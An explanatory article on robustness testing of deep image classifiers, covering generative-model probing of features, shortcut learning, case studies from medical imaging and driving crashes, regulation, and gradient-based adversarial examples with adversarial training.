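# Robustness testing of deep classifiers, and the use of generative models to find which features they rely on

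## Classifiers, features and generative models

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, X-rays into healthy and diseased, or handwritten digits into the numbers 0 to 9. Robustness testing checks whether the classifier's answers stay correct when the inputs change in a specified way, for instance when the light is poor or the animal stands on sand instead of grass. Some of these tests use generative models, networks that produce new images resembling their training images. With a good enough generative model, a tester can make two pictures of the same face, one with glasses and one without, and compare the classifier's output on each.

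### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a grayscale image is a grid of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, uses grids of 28 by 28, so each digit is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 255. The classifier passes this list through its layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds another list of numbers (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write the output of layer $\ell$ as

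$$a^{(\ell)} = \sigma\left(W^{(\ell)}a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\right).$$

The last layer has one output per class. These raw outputs, the logits, can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into positive scores that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(u_k)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}.$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax scores are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A score of 0.67 doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right two times in three, even though the scores look like probabilities. They are better treated as a surrogate for confidence, as Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) do in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*.

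Training sets the weights. For each labelled image, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the score for the correct class $k$. A score of 0.67 gives a loss of 0.4, and a score of 0.09 gives a loss of 2.4. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Developers usually divide their labelled images into three parts. They use the training set to determine the weights, and the validation set to choose between versions of the network, such as ones with more or fewer layers, and to decide when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, to measure accuracy on images that played no part in any of those decisions. MNIST comes with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The division is normally random, so the test images come from the same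 distribution as the training images. Testing is therefore a fair way to check whether the network has merely memorised its training set, but it reveals little about which patterns the network uses.

### Why any predictive pattern will do

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the scores and labels, not on how the network arrived at the scores, so a pattern that happens to correlate with the label can reduce the loss as much as the one the developers intended.

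Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In their training images the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels or by location, and a test set with the same arrangement cannot tell these rules apart because all of them pass. The small network that they trained had picked location. When they moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. (A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, could not have used this rule, so the architecture matters as well as the data.)

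Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows in pastures but fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Grass is a spurious feature for such a classifier because it influences the output but does not determine the correct label.

### Three senses of "feature"

The word "feature" has different meanings in the literature. In textbooks, it often means a raw input value, so an MNIST digit has 784 features, one per pixel. In ordinary speech, it means a property that a person can name, like the slant of a digit or the background of a photograph. In much machine-learning research, it means any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not anybody could name it.

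*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ from images to real numbers. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. A measure of how furry an animal looks can be a useful feature, and so can a measure of faint speckle across the whole image, provided that it correlates with the label.

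In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), Ilyas and colleagues also showed that patterns people have no name for exist in images and that networks can learn from them. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and assigned each training image a new class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then altered the pixel values, by amounts almost too small to see, until an ordinary classifier output "cat", and relabelled the picture as a cat. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3 percent of the original, unaltered test images when the new classes were random, and 43.7 percent when all images of a class received the same new class. Guessing would give 10 percent, and normal training gave 95.3 percent.

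The 43.7 percent result is better evidence than the higher one, because random classes can let a little visible information leak into the new labels. With the fixed swap, everything a person can see in a dog picture points to "cat", so a network that relied on visible properties would get real dogs wrong. To reach 43.7 percent, the network must have relied on the faint patterns.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these small patterns are entangled with ones that people recognise, which would blur the line between patterns people can name and those they can't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some tiny pixel changes fool a network without using any predictive pattern, by exploiting a weakness specific to one set of weights. Neither point overturns the experiment, so a list of nameable properties, however long, may still leave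 out part of what a classifier uses.

From here on, "feature" on its own means a property of an input that can vary, such as background, colour or the presence of glasses. Pixel values are called "pixel values", not features.

### The variational autoencoder

To find out whether a classifier relies on a feature, a tester would ideally compare pairs of images that differ only in that feature. Such pairs are rare among photographs, but generative models can come closer to producing them. The variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), is a good one to learn first because every step is explicit.

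It extends the plain autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training makes the output match the input. The space of all possible codes is the latent space. Bandeira and colleagues describe how a plain autoencoder's codes can collapse into isolated clusters, with empty regions between them that decode to nothing meaningful. Shifting a code slightly to see how the image changes may therefore produce a meaningless image.

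A VAE deals with the holes by adding noise on purpose:

1. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate of the code.
2. The program draws random numbers $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and forms the code $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon$, where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate.
3. The decoder turns $z$ into an image.

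All the randomness comes from $\varepsilon$, so the code varies smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the usual gradient methods can train both networks together.

Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to each real image. Computing this means averaging over every code that might have produced the image, which is not feasible. Training therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed it, the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

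$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right]}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)}_{\text{Kullback–Leibler}}$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image, $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's probability of the image given a code, and $p(z)$ is the prior, a standard normal distribution. The reconstruction term is higher when the decoder recovers $x$ from codes drawn from $q(z|x)$. With a Gaussian decoder, this term is, up to a constant, the negative squared error in the pixel values divided by twice the decoder's variance.

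The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. For these Gaussians it has a closed form,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a KL penalty of zero and carries no information about the image. Moving its mean to 3 adds 4.5 to the penalty, and shrinking its standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8.

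With the reconstruction term alone, training would tend to map each image to its own point in the latent space, far from the others. The KL term penalises this, so the images' latent distributions lie closer together and overlap, and the decoder is also trained on codes between their centres. This is why nearby codes tend to decode to similar images.

VAE images are known to be blurry. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, attributes this to squared error, which favors decoders that average over the images a code might stand for. A very powerful decoder can also learn to generate images without using the code, in which case the KL term drops to zero and changing the code has no effect on the image.

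### Conditional VAEs

A conditional VAE receives some extra information along with the image, often the label. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, build the class $y$ into the model, and for a labelled image the bound becomes

$$\log p(x,y) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y)}\left[\log p(x|y,z)\right] + \log p(y) - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

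The decoder receives the class separately, so the code can hold everything else, which for digits is mostly handwriting style. Varying a two-number code from −5 to 5 with the class fixed produced upright writing on one side of the range and slanted writing on the other, whichever digit was chosen. When a test digit was encoded and only its label was changed, the model drew the other digits in the same handwriting. The bound does not guarantee disentanglement, in which a feature such as slant has its own coordinate.

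Shirvani describes a version by Sohn and colleagues in which the condition can be a whole image instead of a label. For example, the model can turn a painting into a realistic photograph. In this version, the prior over codes also depends on the condition.

### One digit, there and back

Given the 784 pixel values of a test image of a 4, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the code. In the MNIST VAE that Maryam and colleagues use, the code has 400 numbers. To make the test repeatable, the means can serve as the code, without the noise. Decoding them gives a 4 again, perhaps a little softer than the original. Adding a small amount to some of the coordinates before decoding might produce a 4 that leans further to the right, or one whose open top has begun to close. A larger change in the direction that closes the top turns the 4 into a 9. Kingma and Welling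 decoded a grid of two-number codes and obtained a map on which digits gradually change into one another like this.

The decoded 4 is the right "before" picture because encoding and decoding already alter an image, which may itself change the classifier's output. Maryam and colleagues encoded and decoded 100 test images per task. The classifiers still correctly labelled 99 for MNIST, 66 for photographs of house numbers, 39 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for teddy bears from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Differences in the classifiers' listed accuracy, which falls from 99.46 percent on MNIST to 75 percent on ImageNet, explain some of this decline. The fall to 14 is far larger, and poor reconstruction probably explains the rest.

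### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a random vector into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The results are often more realistic than a VAE's, though training can be unstable, and some generators produce only a narrow range of images (mode collapse). The latent space is the space of random vectors, which have 100 numbers for MNIST in the experiments of Maryam and colleagues. Because a GAN has no encoder, a tester who needs a particular photograph has to search for a vector that roughly reproduces it, or train a separate encoder. Maryam and colleagues start from generated images instead, and supply the desired class along with the random vector.

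A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. During training, a fixed rule gradually turns real images into noise. Each step scales down the pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise, $x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon$, until no trace of the original remains (*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, 2026). A network learns to reverse these steps, so it can start from fresh noise and produce a new image. State-of-the-art image generators now use this method. *Generative Models* (2026) compares the noising to an encoder and the denoising to a decoder, but this encoder is not learned and does not compress the image, because the final latent is pure noise with as many numbers as the input. Many systems therefore run the process in the latent space of an autoencoder, which saves computation. One of these is Stable Diffusion,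 which generates images from text. In tests by Maryam and colleagues, its latent vector had 16,384 numbers, even for digits of 784 pixels, and a written prompt also steered the result. The starting noise thus summarizes the image much less than a VAE's code does.

### The basic probing experiment

The same experiment works with all three kinds of model. The classifier under test is the trained network the tester is examining, and $G$ is the decoder or generator.

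1. Choose a code $z$, by encoding a real image or by drawing one at random, and produce the image $G(z)$.
2. Run the classifier on $G(z)$. If it already gives the wrong label, discard this code and choose another.
3. Change the code to $z' = z + \delta \cdot \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ gives the direction and $\delta$ the size of the step.
4. Produce $G(z')$, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs.

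Maryam and colleagues draw $\varepsilon$ at random and begin with steps of a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the range of the code values. They compare the classifier's outputs by their margin, which is the score of the expected class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose the decoded 4 scores 0.90 for "4" and 0.07 for "9", and the altered one scores 0.55 and 0.41. The label has not changed, but the margin has dropped from 0.83 to 0.14. A negative margin means that the classifier now gives a different label. Softmax scores can hide a change when the original score is close to 1, so it helps to look at the logits too. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the logits gives a score of 0.99995, and a gap of 7 still gives 0.9991.

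The meaning of a drop in the margin depends on how the step changed the picture. If only the slant changed, the classifier relies on slant. If the strokes also became thicker, the drop could come from either change or from both. If the step turned the 4 into a 9, the classifier was right to change its answer.

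## Why high test accuracy does not settle safety in high-stakes use

Held-out accuracy is the share of test-set images that a classifier labels correctly. If $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's label for image $x_i$ and $y_i$ is the correct one, then over $n$ test images

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. A developer who measures 99 percent on 10,000 images can be fairly sure that the true figure lies within about 0.2 points of that, as long as future images come from the same distribution as the test set.

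The argument against relying on this number alone, where a wrong label could injure someone, goes as follows:

1. Held-out accuracy estimates performance on data like the training data.
2. Use brings data that differ from the training data.
3. Accuracy is an average, so it can be high even if the classifier does very badly on a rare group.
4. Accuracy counts all errors equally, although some do far more harm than others.
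5. High held-out accuracy therefore can't justify high-stakes use by itself.

The claim about the training data follows from the random split between training and test images, and the claims about averages and the severity of errors follow from arithmetic. Only the claim that data in real use differ from the test data needs outside evidence, and how much the difference matters depends on the application.

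### What an average can hide

Suppose that 1 percent of cases belong to a rare group on which a classifier is 30 percent accurate, and that it is 99 percent accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.01 \times 0.30 + 0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9831,$$

or 98.3 percent. In 10,000 cases it makes 169 errors, and 70 of them fall on the 100 members of the rare group. If it got all 100 wrong, overall accuracy would still be 98.0 percent.

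The share of rare cases can also change between testing and use. At a site where they make up 10 percent of cases, the same classifier would be right only 92.1 percent of the time, even with unchanged accuracy on each group.

Reporting accuracy separately for each group helps, but testers have to know which groups to look for and have enough examples of each. A random test set of 1,000 images would contain about ten members of this group, too few to reliably tell 30 percent accuracy from 60 percent. Training does little to prevent the problem either because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, a network can do well by fitting the majority group while its error rate on under-represented groups stays high.

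### Sensitivity, specificity and calibration

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, accuracy mixes two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. If a fraction $\pi$ of people have the disease,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{specificity}.$$

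When a disease is rare, accuracy is almost equal to specificity. If 100 of 10,000 people are ill, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate but misses all 100 who are ill.

The invented numbers below are for the same 10,000 people. In the last column, a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case counts as 50.

| | Missed cases (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Accuracy | Cost |
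|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80 | 20 | 99.0% | 4,020 |
| Classifier B | 10 | 90 | 99.0% | 590 |
| Human reader | 15 | 400 | 95.9% | 1,150 |

The two classifiers have the same accuracy, but A does nearly seven times as much harm. The ratio of 50 is a medical judgement that cannot be measured from a test set. Developers can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an image. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

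Real models can also have high accuracy but much lower sensitivity. In *Large language models for pneumonia detection in radiology reports via text analysis*, one language model reading radiology reports had 89.2 percent accuracy and 96.6 percent specificity. Its sensitivity was 71.1 percent, so it missed about 29 of every 100 reports with evidence of pneumonia.

Calibration is another property distinct from accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 80 percent of the images with a pneumonia score of 0.8 show pneumonia. A classifier that gave every diseased lung a score of 0.51 and every healthy one 0.49 would have perfect accuracy but very poor calibration. Poor calibration matters whenever a doctor or another program uses the score itself, for example to decide who needs a further scan.

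### A pneumonia classifier in three hospital systems

Radiology provides some of the best evidence that a change of site can matter. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They trained the same type of convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, or on both. They kept 20 percent of the patients at these two systems for testing, and used the Indiana images only as an outside test of pneumonia detection.

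The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
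| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The classifier trained on both sets looks excellent in the pooled test, scoring 0.931, but it does much worse on each hospital system separately. There it performs about the same as the classifiers trained on one system alone.

This happened because pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH ones. About 91 percent of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 in the pooled test.

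A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. When Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

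To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each system. Overall prevalence was always 5 percent, and only the split between the two systems changed. When prevalence was 5 percent at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

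This experiment is stronger evidence than the simple comparison between hospitals, because the sources stayed the same while the gap grew with the imbalance. In the simple comparison, different patients or labelling methods could also explain a drop at a new site, and the text-reading program that labelled the Mount Sinai images did assign pneumonia more liberally. The Indiana results are imprecise, though, because that collection had only 39 images with pneumonia. The confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap, so the growing gap between the two tests is more certain than the decline in Indiana. In two of the five main comparisons, the researchers found no significant drop at a new site.

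The AUC also does not show how many false alarms a classifier would raise in use, or whether its predicted probabilities are accurate. With the threshold set to catch at least 95 percent of cases, the classifier trained on images from both systems flagged 38 of the 39 Indiana images with pneumonia, but also about 2,900 of the 3,768 without it. The researchers chose that threshold using the Indiana images, and a hospital could not do the same until it had labelled cases of its own. Relying on the classifier's predicted probabilities at a new hospital would be risky. For the Mount Sinai classifier on NIH images, the calibration slope was 0.047, where 1 is ideal, so a 10-point rise in predicted probability went with a rise of about half a point in the actual rate of pneumonia.

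Training a classifier for a single hospital does not necessarily avoid this problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent against 32.8 percent).

### Shortcut learning

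Geirhos and colleagues use the star-and-moon network, which classified shapes by their location, as an example of shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions.

An ordinary test set can reveal that a network has memorised its training images (overfitting), but not that it relies on a shortcut. Networks with the same held-out accuracy can still behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification.

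A network is likely to learn a shortcut when the data contain an unintended pattern that predicts the label and is easier to learn than the intended one. Once a simple pattern has brought the cross-entropy loss down, further training does little to make the network learn other patterns. Collecting more images doesn't help if the same correlation holds in the new ones. Removing one clue may not help either. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men and could infer an applicant's gender from the name of a women's college, even without the applicant's own name.

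They also tell a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story was published as a personal recollection, so it is weak evidence about rats, but it illustrates how easily people can misread success at a task.

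Testing in new hospitals will catch some shortcuts, though not those that exist everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A classifier that had learned to detect the tube might do well in any hospital's archive, and then miss the untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department, the one who most needs the diagnosis. (Researchers later found shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers as well.)

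### From a wrong label to a crash

In many systems a classifier's label goes to other software, which decides what to do. The harm from an error then depends on both.

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The table follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents.

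| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
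| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its movement, but discarded them every time the classification changed. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary, and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. As its classification of a woman walking steadily across the road kept changing, it repeatedly predicted that she would either stay still or move along beside the car. It could predict a crossing path for someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributed this to a design that did not account for jaywalking.

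At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. The software then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent violent reactions to false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Classification was only one factor in the crash. The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that, by its own estimate, the revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

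The investigation covered a whole vehicle and gives no reason to think that its classifier had learned a shortcut, but it does show another limit of accuracy. Per-image accuracy is the same whether a classifier calls a pedestrian a vehicle ten times in a row or alternates between two wrong answers. The alternation was an additional problem for this software because each change erased the evidence that the pedestrian was moving.

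The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph, with no braking on record. The Mach-E's collision warning and automatic braking had performed well in tests by three safety organisations, but none of those tests involved approaching a stopped car at more than about 50 mph.

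Ford had also weighed missed vehicles against false alarms. It designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, since the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake suddenly in traffic. In one of the crashes, the radar and camera system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to request braking. The NTSB again gave the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause, with alcohol a factor in one crash. In the other, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor.

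Poor visibility may also cause distribution shift. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the US road safety regulator NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's camera-based driver assistance to an engineering analysis. It had identified nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare. The agency raised concerns that the system failed to detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras, but the upgrade is not a finding of a defect.

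### The comparison with people

People make mistakes too, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfection from a classifier. In Senate testimony, the NTSB put US road deaths in 2018 at 36,560 and linked the large majority of the crashes to human error. If a machine would do less harm than the people or systems it replaces, keeping it out of use leads to avoidable deaths. On this view, the proper test is to compare the machine with what it would replace.

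An incident in Austin, Texas, somewhat supports the objection. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that estimated about 39.3 million such violations.

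The objection's standard is right, but held-out accuracy can't show whether a classifier meets it. In the invented example above, the human reader is less accurate than classifier A but does less than a third of the harm. Someone who compared only their accuracy would replace the reader with the more harmful option. A fair comparison tests both on the same cases, drawn from the conditions of use, and separates errors by kind and by group. Raw totals aren't enough. To compare the 39.3 million violations with Waymo's handful, we would need to know how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus.

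Even then, an error rate may leave out differences between the two sides of the comparison. A radiologist can use a patient's history and symptoms as well as the image. A software fault can affect a whole fleet at once, although one update may also repair it. Waymo's recall over the school bus problem, for example, covered 3,067 vehicles. The alternative to a human driver is also often a human who supervises a machine. In Tempe and in the two Ford crashes, the supervisor did not respond in time, and the NTSB linked the Ford drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation. In such cases, the relevant comparison is between people driving alone and people driving with the system, including how the system changes their behaviour. Where the worst errors are rare, finding a difference may also require a very large number of cases.

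### What the law asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical classifiers as devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance covering the whole life cycle of AI devices (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* summarises the expectations: developers should validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor the device after release for drift, a change in performance over time. In February 2026 the FDA still listed the final version among the documents it planned to issue.

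FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a related document that is already final, covers updates that a manufacturer plans in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the FDA does not consider its guidance legally enforceable. Manufacturers must still meet the binding requirements of device law, but the guidance indicates what evidence the agency wants.

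The European Union's AI Act creates binding duties for "high-risk" systems, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of them. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to give companies access to the necessary technical standards first.

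Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is among the postponed provisions. It requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of all three and perform consistently throughout its life, but sets no minimum accuracy percentage. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. Where appropriate, its security measures must address deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

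## Worst-case robustness to small pixel changes

The adversarial examples that the AI Act mentions are often ordinary images with slightly altered pixel values. The alterations can be too faint for a person to notice and still change the label the classifier assigns. To test for adversarial examples, we first need to define how small a change has to be.

### Robustness within a distance

Let $x$ be an image with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier. The classifier is robust at $x$ within distance $\epsilon$ if

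$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

The images $x+\delta$ that meet this condition form the epsilon ball around $x$, whose shape depends on the norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a value of 100 on the usual 0 to 255 scale can become anything from 92 to 108, and every other value can change by as much at the same time. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a bound on it allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to many.

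Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly throughout the ball:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\leq\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i].$$

This is a worst-case measure, because a single $\delta$ that changes the label makes the image count as a failure. An average-case measure is the fraction of random changes that leave the label the same. If one noise pattern in a million changes the label, average-case robustness at that image is 99.9999 percent and worst-case robustness is zero. *PRBench* (2025) benchmarks average-case robustness, which it calls "probabilistic robustness".

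Researchers try to choose $\epsilon$ small enough that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, although it sometimes doesn't.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the change that raises the score most moves every value by the full $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

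$$\epsilon \, m \, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of the weights and $n$ the number of inputs.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With weights of size 0.001, changing each input by 4/255 can raise or lower the score by about 2.4. Suppose the score is the gap between two logits and starts at 2.2, which corresponds to a softmax score of 0.90. Lowering the gap by 2.4 brings it to about −0.2 and the softmax score to 0.46, so the label flips.

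If each value instead moves up or down by 4/255 at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.006, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the worst-case shift. A classifier can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still fail in the worst case.

Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Pixel changes of that size are large, but people can still read the digits because MNIST images are almost pure black and white.

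They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this. If they were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in a region where the network is exactly linear. In practice, the two lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. Small changes can add up across many inputs, but this doesn't fully explain why deep networks have adversarial examples.

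### Searching with the gradient

A deep network has no single list of weights to read the worst direction from. The tester uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values instead, which gives, for each value, the direction that would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one full-sized step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right).$$

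The gradient is only accurate close to $x$, so one large step can miss adversarial examples that several smaller ones would find. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the epsilon ball.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
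4. Repeat, perhaps 100 times, and record a failure if the label becomes wrong. Otherwise, start again from another random point.

With $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$ on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel value that starts at 100 and is pushed up at every step reaches 108 after four steps and stays there.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image were close together, which suggests that other gradient methods would not find points with much higher loss, though it doesn't prove that no such points exist.

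The same search can also make a classifier more robust. In adversarial training, the program looks for a damaging change to each training image and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

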